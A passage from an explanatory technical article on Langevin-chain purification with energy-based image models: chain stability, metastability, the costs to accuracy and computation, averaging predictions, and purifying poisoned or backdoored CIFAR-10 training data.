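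Even then, chains of a million steps tended to oversaturate, so Hill and colleagues added two fixed terms to the energy:

U(x) = U_θ(x) + U₀(x) + ‖x‖²/(2σ²)

Only U_θ is trained. The last term is a wide bell curve that discourages pixel values far outside the normal range. U₀ is an energy-based model that Hill and colleagues had already trained for short chains, and its images become garish on long ones. It is still useful because it captures roughly what images look like. It also pushes every old image in the bank towards its own characteristic defects, so those defects keep appearing in the training updates and U_θ learns to cancel them. Hill and colleagues compare this to residual networks, which learn a correction to an approximate answer.

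They measured the result by starting 5,000 chains from generated images and computing the FID after 100,000 and after 1 million steps:

| Dataset | Image size | FID after 100,000 steps | FID after 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 49.2 | 51.7 |
| CelebA (faces) | 64×64 | 37.4 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet | 64×64 | 82.3 | 77.8 |

The scores change little when the chains become ten times longer. The faces deteriorate most, and some images are visibly distorted by the end. The images were not good to begin with. The same group reported an FID of 22.1 for its short chains on CIFAR-10, although it used 50,000 samples for that score, and small samples make the score worse. Stability over a million steps came with a clear loss of quality. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that the table also measures how well the model preserves realistic images, since every chain starts from a generator's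 output. The table does not show that the model could produce such images from scratch.

### Models that never sample during training

The normalizing flow, the score-based model and the diffusion model mentioned in the previous section are trained without sampling, which saves computation, but their images became oversaturated over long chains. Hill and colleagues attribute this partly to the absence of sampling. Training that never runs a chain cannot take into account where chains end up, and it has no setting that would keep them stable for longer.

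The failure of Glow, the normalizing flow, is less surprising given that even an exact likelihood can be high for a model that produces mostly garbage. Suppose a model samples from a perfect model of photographs 1% of the time and produces garbage the other 99%. Its log likelihood for each photograph is at most log 100 ≈ 4.6 lower than the perfect model's. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is at most about 0.002 bits per value, which is hard to detect when researchers usually report this measure to two decimal places. Hill and colleagues conclude that the field should judge densities by long chains, though they add that realistic long chains are necessary but not sufficient for a correct density.

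The evidence on diffusion-trained models is less settled. Diffusion recovery likelihood trains a series of energy functions for images with increasing amounts of noise. Its developers reported stable samples after 100,000 steps, but according to Hill and colleagues, they had run 100 steps on each of 1,000 energy functions. Testing one steady state would require running all 100,000 steps on a single function. When Hill and colleagues did this with a version with six noise levels, the images oversaturated. They could not test the original claim directly because the 1,000-level version was not publicly available.

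Zhang, Tan and Ou (2023), in *Persistently Trained, Diffusion-assisted Energy-based Models*, got mixed results from the same method. Its long chains were stable on a two-dimensional test problem. On handwritten digits, they preserved the digit but added stray specks.

### Stable chains with the wrong energies

Zhang and colleagues also showed that a persistently trained model can pass the long-chain test and still assign the wrong probabilities. They drew 750 numbers from a narrow bell curve around −2 and 250 from one around 2, and trained an energy function on them with a persistent bank. Long chains that started from the data kept the 3:1 proportion, but the learned energy was lower around 2, which would make the rarer cluster more probable. In other training runs, the energy was lower around −2.

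This happens because the chains almost never cross the empty region between clusters. Adding a constant to the energy of one whole cluster leaves the gradient inside it unchanged, so the chains behave as before and the samples still match the data. Training therefore doesn't correct the offset, and the difference in energy between clusters is arbitrary even though the energy is right within each one.

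To fix this, they train a single energy function U(x, t) over images x and noise levels t, using clean and noised images together. Sampling alternates between Langevin steps at the current noise level and a random choice of a new one. An image can move up to a noise level where the clusters blur together, then come down in a different cluster. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, this was the only method they tried that both gave stable long chains and produced realistic images from noise. An ordinary persistent model was stable too, but its digits became badly twisted. When 5% of the bank came from fresh noise, long chains turned most digits into 1s.

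To check the energies, Zhang and colleagues trained on images of clothing and tested whether the model gave handwritten digits a higher energy. A score of 1 means the model separates digits from clothing perfectly, and 0.5 means chance. The new method scored 0.93, ordinary persistent training 0.83 and Glow 0.35, so Glow usually assigned the digits a higher probability than the clothing. Both datasets contain small grey-scale images, and they leave more complex ones to future work.

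This fault matters less for purification than for density estimation. The defender wants a chain that starts at a horse to stay among horses, and has little need for the correct relative probability of horses and ships. The fault does weaken one argument for purification, that an attacked image must have higher energy than a natural one, because energies can only be compared reliably between images in the same region.

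### Newer models and longer chains

*Energy Matching* (Balcerak, Amiranashvili and colleagues, 2025) greatly improved image quality, reaching an FID of 3.34 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 25 for Du and colleagues' 2020 model. Training begins with flow matching, which pairs each noise image with a real one and trains a network to give the velocity along the straight line between them. Here the velocity is the negative gradient of a single energy function. This stage needs no sampling and takes 145,000 updates. Another 2,000 updates add the usual comparison between real images and samples, using 200-step Langevin chains, half started from real images and half from noise.

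After flow matching alone, image quality dropped sharply when sampling continued past the 100 steps that bring an image from noise to the data, because nothing held the image in place once it arrived. After the brief second stage of training, quality levelled off by 325 steps. The noise in these chains is τ ≈ 0.014 per step, almost the value that Nijkamp and colleagues had recommended. This is encouraging for purification, but 325 steps is about a fifth of a 1,500-step defence chain, and only the last 225 or so of those 325 steps include noise.

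Wang and Du (2025), in *Equilibrium Matching*, train a network to output a gradient that points from real images towards noise and shrinks to zero at the real images. Following it downhill for 250 steps gave an FID of 1.90 on ImageNet at 256×256. They prove that, for an ideal network, training images are resting points that attract nearby points. The network can also clean up a partly noised image without being told how much noise it contains, as a purifier would need to. But the sampler is an optimiser without the noise term, so it has no steady state in the sense used for Langevin chains, and its stability is a different property from theirs. The network also outputs a gradient directly, which only approximately corresponds to an energy. A smaller version had an FID of 57.5, which rose to between 73 and 76 when Wang and Du trained it to output a true energy instead.

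The largest model trained on its own Langevin samples still gets somewhat worse by FID when its chains run much longer than in training. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) trained a transformer with 609 million weights on compressed versions of ImageNet images, using 40 sampling steps per update. They present the freedom to sample for longer as a strength of energy-based models. Going from 40 to 60 steps improved the FID to 3.82. Between 60 and 120 steps the images became sharper and easier to recognise, but the FID got worse because the samples grew less diverse. Lee and colleagues set the step size and the noise independently, so their sampler also lacks the balance between the two that would make p its steady state.

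None of these methods was designed to keep a photograph stable over 1,500 noisy steps. A diffusion or flow model with an FID below 4 may do this worse than the 2022 purifier, even though the purifier's samples are far cruder. The headline scores come from chains of 60 to 325 steps, so they don't show which is better at it. Testing this would require starting chains from real photographs, running them with the noise on for as long as the defence requires, and tracking the FID along the way.

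## Why a Langevin chain might erase an attack and keep the class

Even if a model keeps photographs realistic for 1,500 steps, it works as a defence only if the chain removes the attack before it loses the class. In 2020 Hill and colleagues gave two reasons to expect this, one from the theory of Markov chains and one from chaos theory. Mitchell, who co-wrote that paper, sets out both again in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense using Energy-Based Image Models* (2022). The Markov-chain argument rests on a theorem that covers only half of what the defence needs, and the chaos argument rests on a single measurement that is hard to interpret.

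### What convergence guarantees

In a Markov chain, each new image depends only on the current image and fresh noise. Suppose one Langevin chain starts from a clean photograph and another from its attacked copy. Both follow the same random rule, so no step can make their possible results easier to tell apart, and a step can make them more alike.

Total variation distance, V, measures how much the distributions of the two chains differ. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. If an observer receives an image from one of the two chains, each equally likely, the best possible guess of which chain it came from is right with probability (1 + V)/2. V is 1 before the chains begin, and it can only stay level or fall as they run.

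As the number of steps grows, V falls to 0, provided that exp(−U) has a finite total over all possible images. A plain convolutional network does not guarantee a finite total, because its energy could keep falling in some direction far from any real image. The group later added a wide Gaussian term for its million-step models, and this term makes the total finite.

The theorem holds for any pair of starting images, so a long enough chain erases the class along with the attack. It gives no practical estimate of how many steps it takes to erase either one.

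The theorem also assumes that the chain can move freely. One earlier energy-based defence kept its samples inside a small ball around the submitted image. Such a chain also has a steady state, but that state depends on the ball's centre, which the attacker chose. Mitchell argues that the edge of the ball preserves part of the attack however long the chain runs.

*Robustifying models against adversarial attacks by Langevin dynamics* describes the aim of the sampling more specifically as driving an attacked image towards dense regions of its own, unknown class. Convergence alone cannot achieve that, so something has to keep the chain near the class it started in.

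### Staying in one region

Hill and colleagues rely on metastability, the tendency of a chain to stay in one region for a long time before moving to another. This is usually a problem in sampling, but in purification it preserves the class.

Nijkamp and colleagues connect the idea to John Hopfield's 1982 model of associative memory, in which the low points of an energy function act as stored memories. A chain that starts from a corrupted memory gradually moves to the nearby low point, which is the corrected version. They also treat long chains started from real images as approximate samples from the model, even when the chains cannot cross between regions, because each chain still follows the density around it. A chain can therefore reach a steady state within one region, where it samples the model's density restricted to that region. By then it has erased any attack that only moved the image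 within the region.

A one-dimensional example shows how far apart the two time scales can be. Let

U(x) = h(x² − 1)²

This energy is zero at x = −1 and x = 1, with a hump of height h at x = 0. The left well stands for ships and the right well for horses, and τ = 0.1.

At the bottom of either well the energy has curvature 8h, so each Langevin step shrinks a small displacement from the bottom by a fraction (τ²/2) × 8h = 0.04h. For h = 6 that is 24% per step, which leaves less than 1% of the displacement after 20 steps. If each step counts as τ² = 0.01 units of time, the chain relaxes within its well in about 1/(4h) units.

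The chain leaves the well only when a run of noise carries it over the hump against the gradient. This takes about (2.22/h)eʰ units of time on average, according to a formula that the physicist Hendrik Kramers derived for chemical reactions. The formula is most accurate for high humps, and its estimate is somewhat too low at h = 3.

| Height of the hump, h | Steps to relax within a well | Average steps before crossing | Chance of being in the wrong well after 1,500 steps |
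|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1,500 | 43% |
| 6 | 4 | 15,000 | 9% |
| 9 | 3 | 200,000 | 0.7% |

Relaxation takes a few steps in every row, while the crossing time grows exponentially with the height of the hump. After relaxation and before crossing, the chain's position no longer depends on exactly where it started, but the chain is still in the same well. With h = 9, a defender could stop almost anywhere between 20 and 1,500 steps and get good results. With h = 3, a chain of 1,500 steps does little better than a coin toss.

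A photograph has 3,072 values instead of one, which makes both time scales harder to predict. A region of image space can have many exits, and a chain tends to leave over the lowest energy barrier, so every barrier has to be high enough to keep it in. Relaxation also takes longer in directions where natural images vary more. Where their standard deviation is 0.5, it takes about 5,000 steps at the defence's τ of 0.01. After 1,500 steps, a chain has therefore lost the fine details of its starting image but still depends on the broad ones.

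This fits Hill and colleagues' observation that chains of any practical length always kept some dependence on the starting image. They did not measure how high the barriers are in their model or how long chains take to cross them. Their evidence for a useful period is that the classifier still recognised most purified images at chain lengths they chose by experiment.

### Regions and class boundaries

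The chain and the classifier are separate systems, and the defence works only if they divide the classes at the same boundaries. Suppose that in the double well with h = 6 the classifier labels positive x "horse" and negative x "ship", except that it wrongly labels the interval from 0.70 to 0.75 "ship". An attacker moves a horse from x = 1 to x = 0.72. After a few dozen Langevin steps, its position within the right-hand well hardly depends on where it started, and it is in the faulty interval only about 3% of the time, so the unchanged classifier usually labels it "horse" again.

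Suppose the classifier has no such fault but puts the boundary between ships and horses at 0.9 instead of 0. A chain that never leaves the right-hand well is below 0.9 almost a third of the time, so the classifier mislabels almost a third of the purified horses, whether or not they were attacked. A longer chain would not help, because the chain already samples the well correctly.

Hill and colleagues therefore state that purification succeeds when the model's metastable regions align with the classifier's class boundaries. They report that this alignment arises naturally between a stable energy-based model and an ordinarily trained classifier. Their evidence is indirect, because they inferred the alignment from accuracy on purified images and did not map the regions.

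Training does not force the energy-based model's regions to match the classes, because it uses no labels. The model could divide horses into several regions, which would do no harm, or put some cats and dogs in the same region, which would lower accuracy at any chain length. Classes that look alike probably suffer most. Mitchell expects a more stable image appearance to help most where classification depends on precise details.

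### Could the noise do it alone?

Judged one pixel value at a time, the noise looks strong enough to destroy an attack without any help from the energy function. Over 1,500 steps without the gradient, its standard deviation reaches

σ = 0.01 × √1500 ≈ 0.39

That is about twelve times the ℓ∞ limit, but the comparison is misleading because the attacker changes all 3,072 values in one coordinated pattern, whose Euclidean length d can reach 1.74.

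The noise has a standard deviation of 0.39 along every direction, including the direction of the attack. The attack therefore shifts the whole cloud of possible results by about 4.5 standard deviations. For two such clouds the total variation distance has a simple formula, in which Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

V = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1 ≈ 0.97

An observer who knew the attack pattern could tell the attacked cloud from the clean one almost 99% of the time. The calculation uses pixel values from 0 to 1, as Mitchell gives them. If τ = 0.01 applies instead to values from −1 to 1, the scale that Nijkamp and colleagues used, the attack is twice as long relative to the noise and V is practically 1.

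An attack limited to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 is much harder to detect. V is about 0.48, and the observer is right 74% of the time.

These figures are only an illustration. A classifier is not an ideal observer, and it might not respond to an attack that is still detectable in principle. The classifier would also fail on many clean images, since Mitchell lists heavy Gaussian noise among the transformations that greatly reduce an ordinary classifier's accuracy. More noise does not solve the problem either. The random walk would need about 480,000 steps to bring V down to 0.1, and by then the noise on each pixel value would be seven times the range from black to white.

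The drift, the part of each step that follows the energy gradient, must therefore erase most of the attack. It has to bring the clean and attacked chains together along the attack direction while leaving the photograph recognisable. To estimate how strong it must be, suppose the model's density along that direction is a bell curve of spread s, so the energy is x²/(2s²). Then K steps shrink the gap between the two chains by a factor of exp(−Kτ²/(2s²)), and the noise levels off at a spread of s instead of growing without limit. For K = 1,500 and τ = 0.01, V falls to 0.1 when s is about 0.14. When s is 0.3, the observer can still identify the attacked chain 92% of the time.

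The chain can remove an attack along directions in which natural images vary little. Many attacks look like fine speckle, and photographs probably vary little along most speckled patterns, so the chain may well remove those attacks. It has much less effect on changes that also occur among natural photographs, such as a gradual shift in shading. An attacker who knows the model could look for a pattern that fools the classifier and consists mainly of such changes, and the theory does not rule out that one exists.

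### The energy of attacked images

If the drift removes attacks, attacked images should have higher energy than the originals, but Hill and colleagues found only a marginal difference. In Mitchell's plot of their comparison, the two groups overlap heavily on an axis from about −6,000 to 2,000, while images of uniform noise have energies between 72,000 and 82,000.

The overlap is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the energies of natural images differ by thousands of units. If an attack raised the energy of each photograph by 100 units, the shift would be hard to see on this plot, but the attacked copy would be e¹⁰⁰ times less probable than the original under the model.

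A rough estimate suggests a shift of that order or larger. The largest ℓ∞ attack moves a photograph about a twelfth of the distance to a noise image, which would add around 500 units if the energy rose with the square of the distance. The real energy function may not rise that way, and attackers choose the direction of the change deliberately. Comparing each photograph with its own attacked copy would be more informative. The published comparison between two groups of images does not show how strongly the model pulls any one image back.

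Higher energy in attacked images would not show that a chain erases the attack either, because the chain moves towards typical images of its region, and noise keeps these well above the region's lowest energy. In a Gaussian region with 3,072 dimensions, a typical sample has an energy about 1,536 above the minimum, with a standard deviation of 39. A clean photograph could easily have lower energy than that, and purification would then raise it. Whether an attack disappears depends on the shape of the energy function along the attack's direction, which a histogram of energies does not show.

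### The chaos argument

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting point grow exponentially. The maximal Lyapunov exponent λ measures the rate. If δ(t) is the gap at time t between two copies that began an infinitesimal distance apart, then

λ = lim (1/t) log( |δ(t)| / |δ(0)| ) as t → ∞

When λ is positive, neighbouring paths separate. When it is negative, they converge.

For a Langevin chain, both copies have to receive the same noise, which then cancels when one copy is subtracted from the other. The gap changes only because the two copies have slightly different gradients:

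δ becomes δ − (τ²/2)Hδ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy. The gap shrinks where the energy curves upwards and grows where it curves downwards. In the double well with h = 6, it shrinks by 24% per step at the bottom of a well and grows by 12% at the top of the hump. The chain spends nearly all its time near the bottom of a well, so λ is negative and the chain is not chaotic. It still erases an attack within a few dozen steps, so erasing an attack does not require chaos.

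Hill and colleagues measured the exponent λ for their trained model with a standard method from 1976. They followed two nearby paths for a short time, recorded how much the gap between them had grown, reset the gap to its original size, and averaged the growth over many rounds. They repeated this with η, the factor that multiplies the noise, set to values from 0.01 to 10. The exponent was 0 at low noise and positive at high noise, and η = 1, the setting used in training and defence, was just above the transition.

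Long chains gave realistic images in the same narrow range around η = 1. Hill and colleagues interpret this as a critical balance between the gradient, which builds up patterns, and the noise, which breaks them down. The match is striking, but the measurement leaves several questions open.

The paper does not report the exact value of the exponent λ at η = 1, which greatly affects how much a small gap grows. If λ is 0.001 per step, 1,500 steps enlarge the gap about 4.5 times. If λ is 0.01, the same number of steps enlarges it about three million times. Both values would look "just above zero" on the paper's plot, whose axis runs from 0 to 0.3.

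The Lyapunov exponent of 0 measured at low noise is also puzzling. Hill and colleagues argue that the exponent cannot be negative because the direction of the gradient flow neither stretches nor shrinks. That argument fails for a single Gaussian, where the distance between any two trajectories driven by the same noise shrinks at a steady rate.

The network's activation function is a likelier explanation. Du and colleagues point out that the original energy model uses leaky ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.05. This makes the network piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero except where the pieces meet. An infinitesimal gap between two copies therefore passes through every Langevin step unchanged, and the exponent as defined is exactly 0 at any noise level. The positive readings must come from gaps large enough to put the two copies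 on different linear pieces. Such sensitivity can be real, but its measured size depends on the size of the gap, which Mitchell does not give. The same test would be easier to interpret on the model that Du and colleagues trained with a smooth activation function.

Even a reliable positive Lyapunov exponent would not show that the chain erases attacks. A chaotic system without noise can be reversible, so its final state still determines where it started. Chaos enlarges the difference between the clean chain and the attacked one, which is harmless only if both stay in a region that the classifier labels correctly.

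Chaos in the chain more plausibly helps by confusing the attacker. Hill and colleagues suggest that the chain magnifies each small adjustment to an attack, so a gradient computed in one round gives little guidance for the next. They did not test this explanation separately, and Mitchell left the link between chaos and defence to future work. Du and colleagues measured 6% accuracy under exact gradients, which suggests that any chaos in their smooth model did little to hinder the attack.

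## How many steps to run, and what is lost on the way

The theory does not determine how many steps the defender should run. Hill and colleagues chose the number by experiment, and their results depend as much on how the energy-based model was trained as on chain length.

### Accuracy against chain length

In 2020, Hill and colleagues measured natural and robust accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images for chains of many lengths. They attacked each version of the defence with PGD, adapted using EOT and BPDA. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the attack's gradient over several random runs of the chain, here seven. BPDA runs the real chain forwards but computes the gradient as if the chain had left the image unchanged. Their main evaluation averaged the gradient over 15 runs, so this attack was a little weaker and the accuracies were slightly higher.

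Chains of up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness. With longer chains, robust accuracy rose gradually and levelled off at around 2,000 steps. Hill and colleagues chose 1,500 steps as a compromise between robustness, natural accuracy and computing time.

The rate at which a chain forgets its starting point fits this curve. Along a direction where the density is a bell curve of spread s, K steps leave a fraction exp(−Kτ²/(2s²)) of any difference between two starting images. With τ = 0.01 and pixel values from 0 to 1, this gives:

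| Spread of natural images, s | Left after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,500 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 61% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 88% | 15% | 0% |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | 98% | 74% | 14% |

Running 100 steps gave almost no robustness, though it would remove most of an attack that lay only along the directions where natural images vary least. A typical attack therefore probably extends to directions where they vary by 0.1 or more. By 1,500 steps, the chain has erased most differences along directions where images vary by about 0.1, but it keeps about three quarters of those along the broadest directions, which carry overall shape and colour.

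Part of the rise in robustness may come from a weaker attack. BPDA assumes that the purified image is close to the submitted one, which becomes less true as the chain gets longer. A longer chain removes more of the adversarial perturbation and also makes the attacker's gradient less accurate, and the curve doesn't show how much each effect contributes.

Hill and colleagues avoided this problem in another test by computing the attack on the classifier alone, so that it was the same for every chain length, and then purifying the attacked images. The classifier got 0.01% of them right after 10 steps and 78.9% after 1,500. The chain can therefore erase an attack computed without it. These results are much weaker evidence that 1,500 steps are enough against an attacker who accounts for the chain, since an attack using exact gradients later reduced the accuracy of a close copy of the defence to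 6%.

### The same test with an unstable model

Hill and colleagues repeated the experiment with the model they had trained with Adam throughout, whose long chains produce oversaturated images. It did not reach high robust accuracy at any chain length, because it made photographs unrecognisable before the chains were long enough to remove an attack. Long chains also ruined its natural accuracy, which limits robust accuracy because the evaluation counts an image as lost if the defended classifier misclassifies it before any attack.

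The failure fits the rapid rise in this model's FID when its chains start from training images. In 2022 Hill and colleagues plotted FID for models tuned to different chain lengths, using 5,000 chains started from a generator's images. The defence model kept a reasonably low FID for about 2,000 steps. The model meant for generating images had its lowest FID after about 250 steps, which is too few for a defence on CIFAR-10.

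Hill and colleagues also tried a pretrained score-based model, which outputs the gradient of the log density directly. It pushed natural images towards oversaturation so quickly that natural accuracy collapsed before any robustness appeared. Yoon, Hwang and Lee had reported a working defence with this type of model in *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021). Hill and colleagues could not get one to work when they started the chains directly from the submitted images, though they thought a defence with a score-based model should be possible.

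A defence needs a low FID, but a low FID does not guarantee that the chain keeps each image's class, because the score compares whole sets of images. If a chain turned every horse into a realistic ship and every ship into a realistic horse, the FID would hardly change, but the classifier would label all of them wrongly. The FID can therefore help explain why an unstable model fails, but not why a stable one still loses accuracy.

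### The price in natural accuracy

On CIFAR-10, the classifier's natural accuracy fell from 95.3% without the defence to 84.1% with 1,500 steps, which more than tripled its error rate. A chain of 10 steps did not reduce accuracy (95.9%). The 2022 model had better robust accuracy but a natural accuracy of only 79%. Adversarial training lowers natural accuracy less, by about 7.6 points on average for the models on RobustBench.

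The loss is much larger on CIFAR-100, which has the same number and size of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of ten. The classes come in groups of five similar ones, such as maple, oak, palm, pine and willow trees. Natural accuracy with the defence was 51.7%. Zagoruyko and Komodakis got about 80% with the same classifier design and no defence, so purification probably lowered accuracy by nearly 30 points. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with ten classes, the defended classifier reached 92.2%.

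Accuracy drops first on fine-grained classes because the chain erases the details that distinguish them, just as it erases an attack. A horse and a ship differ in shape, background and colour, which mostly survive 1,500 steps. A maple and an oak differ in the texture of the foliage and the outline of the crown, which in a picture 32 pixels wide come down to small differences in a few pixels. The chain replaces these with other details that are equally plausible under the model.

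*PureEBM* (Pooladzandi, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the effect with an attacked picture of a horse. The chain gives it features more typical of horses, and the result looks like a horse but not exactly like the original one. This is harmless if the classifier only has to recognise a horse, but not if it has to name the breed.

The energy-based model is also trained on only 500 images per class on CIFAR-100, compared with 5,000 on CIFAR-10, which makes it more likely to put maples and oaks in the same region.

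Hill and colleagues propose making images more stable under Langevin sampling. This would reduce the damage from distorted images. It may help less on CIFAR-100 than they hope, because a chain can keep every image realistic and still turn one kind of tree into another. To prevent this, the model would also have to put the classes in separate regions, or the chain would have to be short enough to preserve their details.

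### Fewer, larger steps on ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred dog breeds, so the loss of detail ought to be severe. For their defence at 224×224 pixels, Hill and colleagues ran only 200 steps and raised the noise from τ = 0.01 to τ = 0.02. How far a chain moves towards its steady state depends on Kτ², so one step at 0.02 is equivalent to four at 0.01. The 200 steps therefore correspond to about 800 of the CIFAR-10 steps, roughly half of the 1,500 used there. Along a direction with a spread of 0.2, the ImageNet chain preserves 37% of a difference between starting images, compared with 15% for the CIFAR-10 chain.

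On 10,000 validation images, natural accuracy was 68.4% and robust accuracy was 41.8% under an attack limited to 2/255. That limit is a quarter of the one for CIFAR-10, which partly explains why a milder chain could work. Hill and colleagues support using 200 steps with a curve of accuracy against chain length, where 200 steps gives reasonable natural and robust accuracy. They measured robustness with BPDA, as on CIFAR-10, so the same doubt applies to the curve.

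Larger steps save computation, but the chain diverges if the step size τ is more than twice the spread of the data in the narrowest direction. Hill and colleagues added noise of size 0.03 to the ImageNet training images, compared with 0.02 for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet training data therefore have a spread of at least 0.03 in every direction, which is wide enough for steps of 0.02.

### More sampling during training

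A defender can also use more computation in training, so that the model damages images less over a defence chain of fixed length. Crum, Sunny and colleagues (2023), in *On the Computational Cost of Stochastic Security*, measured how much this helps. They wanted to know whether faster sampling, perhaps on a future quantum computer, would have any practical use in machine learning.

They trained five energy-based models on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the number of Langevin steps per training update: 50, 75, 100, 150 or 200. They followed Hill and colleagues closely, using the same small network and a persistent bank without rejuvenation, and switching from Adam to SGD halfway through 250,000 updates. At test time, they used each model to run 1,500 Langevin steps on 150 copies of each image, then averaged the classifier's scores over the copies.

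Most of the tests used attacks on the classifier alone, with 1,000 images and perturbation limits up to 11/255. The models trained with more steps restored more of the attacked images to their correct labels. The error fell roughly exponentially with the number of training steps, but slowly. An adaptive attack with BPDA and EOT at 8/255 lowered accuracy considerably for all five models, though the models trained with longer chains were again more robust.

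Their second measure was calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. They sorted the predictions into 20 groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. If the classifier is 90% confident about a group of images and gets 70% of them right, the gap for that group is 0.2. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. On attacked and purified images, this error fell gradually as the number of training steps rose.

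Crum and colleagues then extended the trend to estimate how many steps per update would restore the classifier's original accuracy:

| Attack limit (in 255ths) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected training steps per update | 338 | 450 | 380 | 247 | 655 | 553 | 419 |

These projections are rough. A stronger attack should not be easier to undo than a weaker one, yet the figure for 5/255 is less than half that for 7/255. All the projections go beyond the 200 steps that Crum and colleagues tested, and they trained only one model for each setting, so differences between training runs could account for some of the trend.

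The value for an attack limit of 0 is more informative because it means that purification also lowered accuracy on unattacked images, and that more sampling during training would reduce this loss. Natural accuracy did improve with longer training chains in their adaptive test. Much of the gain in robustness may therefore come from chains that damage images less, rather than from chains that remove attacks better, as one would expect if more sampling makes a model more stable.

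Training with 450 steps per update would take about 3.25 days on a single Tesla V100S GPU. A defender trains the model only once but has to run the defence chain on every image.

### Running cost

At 13 seconds per batch of 100 images, one chain of 1,500 steps takes 0.13 seconds on the RTX 2070 Super that Hill and colleagues used. The defence averages 150 chains for each prediction:

150 × 0.13 s ≈ 20 seconds per image

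Classifying a CIFAR-10 image this way requires 225,000 gradient evaluations of the energy-based model, so the 10,000 test images take about 54 hours on one GPU, not counting the time to compute attacks. On ImageNet, with 200 steps and 64 chains, each prediction requires 12,800 evaluations, but the images are 49 times larger and the network is much bigger.

Hill and colleagues compare the defender's running time with the attacker's. One PGD step on the large classifier takes about as long as 30 Langevin steps with the small energy-based model, so 50 PGD steps take about as long as one defence chain. They conclude that the defender can purify images as fast as someone who attacks the classifier alone can produce them. That comparison assumes one chain per image, and a defender who runs 150 chains takes 150 times as long. An attacker who includes the defence in the attack has to run it too.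 Fifty attack steps with 15 chains each take 750 chains, only five times as many as the defender runs for a single prediction.

More graphics cards can run the 150 chains in parallel, but each chain has to take its 1,500 steps one after another, so extra hardware cannot make the wait shorter than the time for one chain. Yoon and colleagues described the thousand or more steps that energy-based purification typically needs as computationally demanding even on modern hardware, which was one argument for looking at other generative models.

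### Cleaning poisoned training data

Langevin chains take far less compute when they clean a training set, because each image needs only one chain, once. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds faint changes to a small share of the training images, often 1%, so that the trained classifier makes chosen mistakes. A backdoor attack, for instance, makes it mislabel any image that contains a certain faint pattern. Pooladzandi and colleagues ran every training image through a Langevin chain, trained an ordinary classifier on the results, and left the test images as they were. The purified poisoned images were closest to the clean originals after about 150 steps. Beyond 250 steps, the chain moved the images further from the originals than the poison had.

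They varied the chain length with a classifier that trains in seconds and a backdoor attack called Narcissus on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images:

| Langevin steps | Average success of the backdoor | Highest success for any class | Natural accuracy | Purification and training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.4% | 95.7% | 94.0% | 7 s |
| 25 | 10.6% | 84.6% | 92.8% | 55 s |
| 50 | 2.2% | 3.7% | 92.4% | 93 s |
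| 150 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 91.5% | 245 s |
| 300 | 1.7% | 2.9% | 90.6% | 478 s |

Fifty steps stop this poisoning attack, whereas 100 steps gave almost no protection against attacks on test images. Poisoning is easier to defend against because the poisoner has to choose the changes before the chain runs and before the classifier exists, and enough of the pattern has to survive in enough images for the classifier to learn it. Someone attacking a test image can instead run the finished system, see how the loss changes, and adjust the image repeatedly until its label flips. In the poisoning defense, the classifier also trains on purified images, so it gets used to the details that the chain adds.

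The poisons in these tests were not designed to survive a chain either. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which extended the method to diffusion models, took its poisons from earlier work. Narcissus was a weak test of a purifier, because saving the images as JPEG files cut its average success on a standard classifier to 1.8%, almost as low as the 1.4% with 150 Langevin steps, and natural accuracy was the same.

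When Bhat and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images instead of 1%, the backdoor still worked 52% of the time on average after purification with the energy-based model, and almost always for the worst class. Their diffusion model reduced the average to 6%, but its 75 steps took 4,181 seconds on CIFAR-10, against 923 seconds for the 150 Langevin steps. *PureGen* treats the time as negligible because a purified dataset can serve many classifiers, but *PureVQ-GAN* (2025) rejects both models as too computationally demanding for large training pipelines. It replaces the chain with a network that compresses each image into a limited set of codes and reconstructs it from them, on the hypothesis that compression will remove a faint poison.

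## Averaging many chains into one prediction

Two Langevin chains that start from the same image end at different images. A classifier that receives one purified copy may therefore label a picture "horse" on one run and "ship" on the next, which makes it unclear when an attack has succeeded. In 2020, Hill and colleagues addressed this by redefining the classifier.

### One expected output

Let T(x) be the image that a chain of K Langevin steps produces from x, and let f be the ordinary classifier, whose raw class scores are called logits. T(x) is random, but its distribution depends only on x. Hill and colleagues define the defended classifier as the average of the logits over all possible chains:

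F(x) = E[ f(T(x)) ]

The prediction is the class with the largest value in F(x). The defender cannot compute the expectation F(x) exactly, so they run H independent chains and average the logits. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches F(x) as H grows.

F(x) is a fixed list of numbers for each image, so whether F misclassifies an attacked image does not depend on the noise the chains draw. F also gives the attacker a definite target, and the usual attack estimates the gradient for that target by averaging over several chains (EOT).

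The number of chains needed depends on the image. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation, across chains, of the margin by which the correct class's logit exceeds its closest rival's. If the margins are normally distributed, averaging H chains gives the right label with probability Φ(m√H/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. When m is twice s, a single chain is right 98% of the time. When m is only s/8, a single chain is right 55% of the time, 15 chains 69% and 150 chains 94%. Reaching 99% would take about 350 chains, and halving m would quadruple that number.

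Majority voting is a simpler alternative to averaging logits. If one chain is right with probability 0.55 and every error goes to the same wrong class, a majority of 15 chains is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 151 about 89%. Voting does slightly worse than averaging here because it discards the size of each chain's margin.

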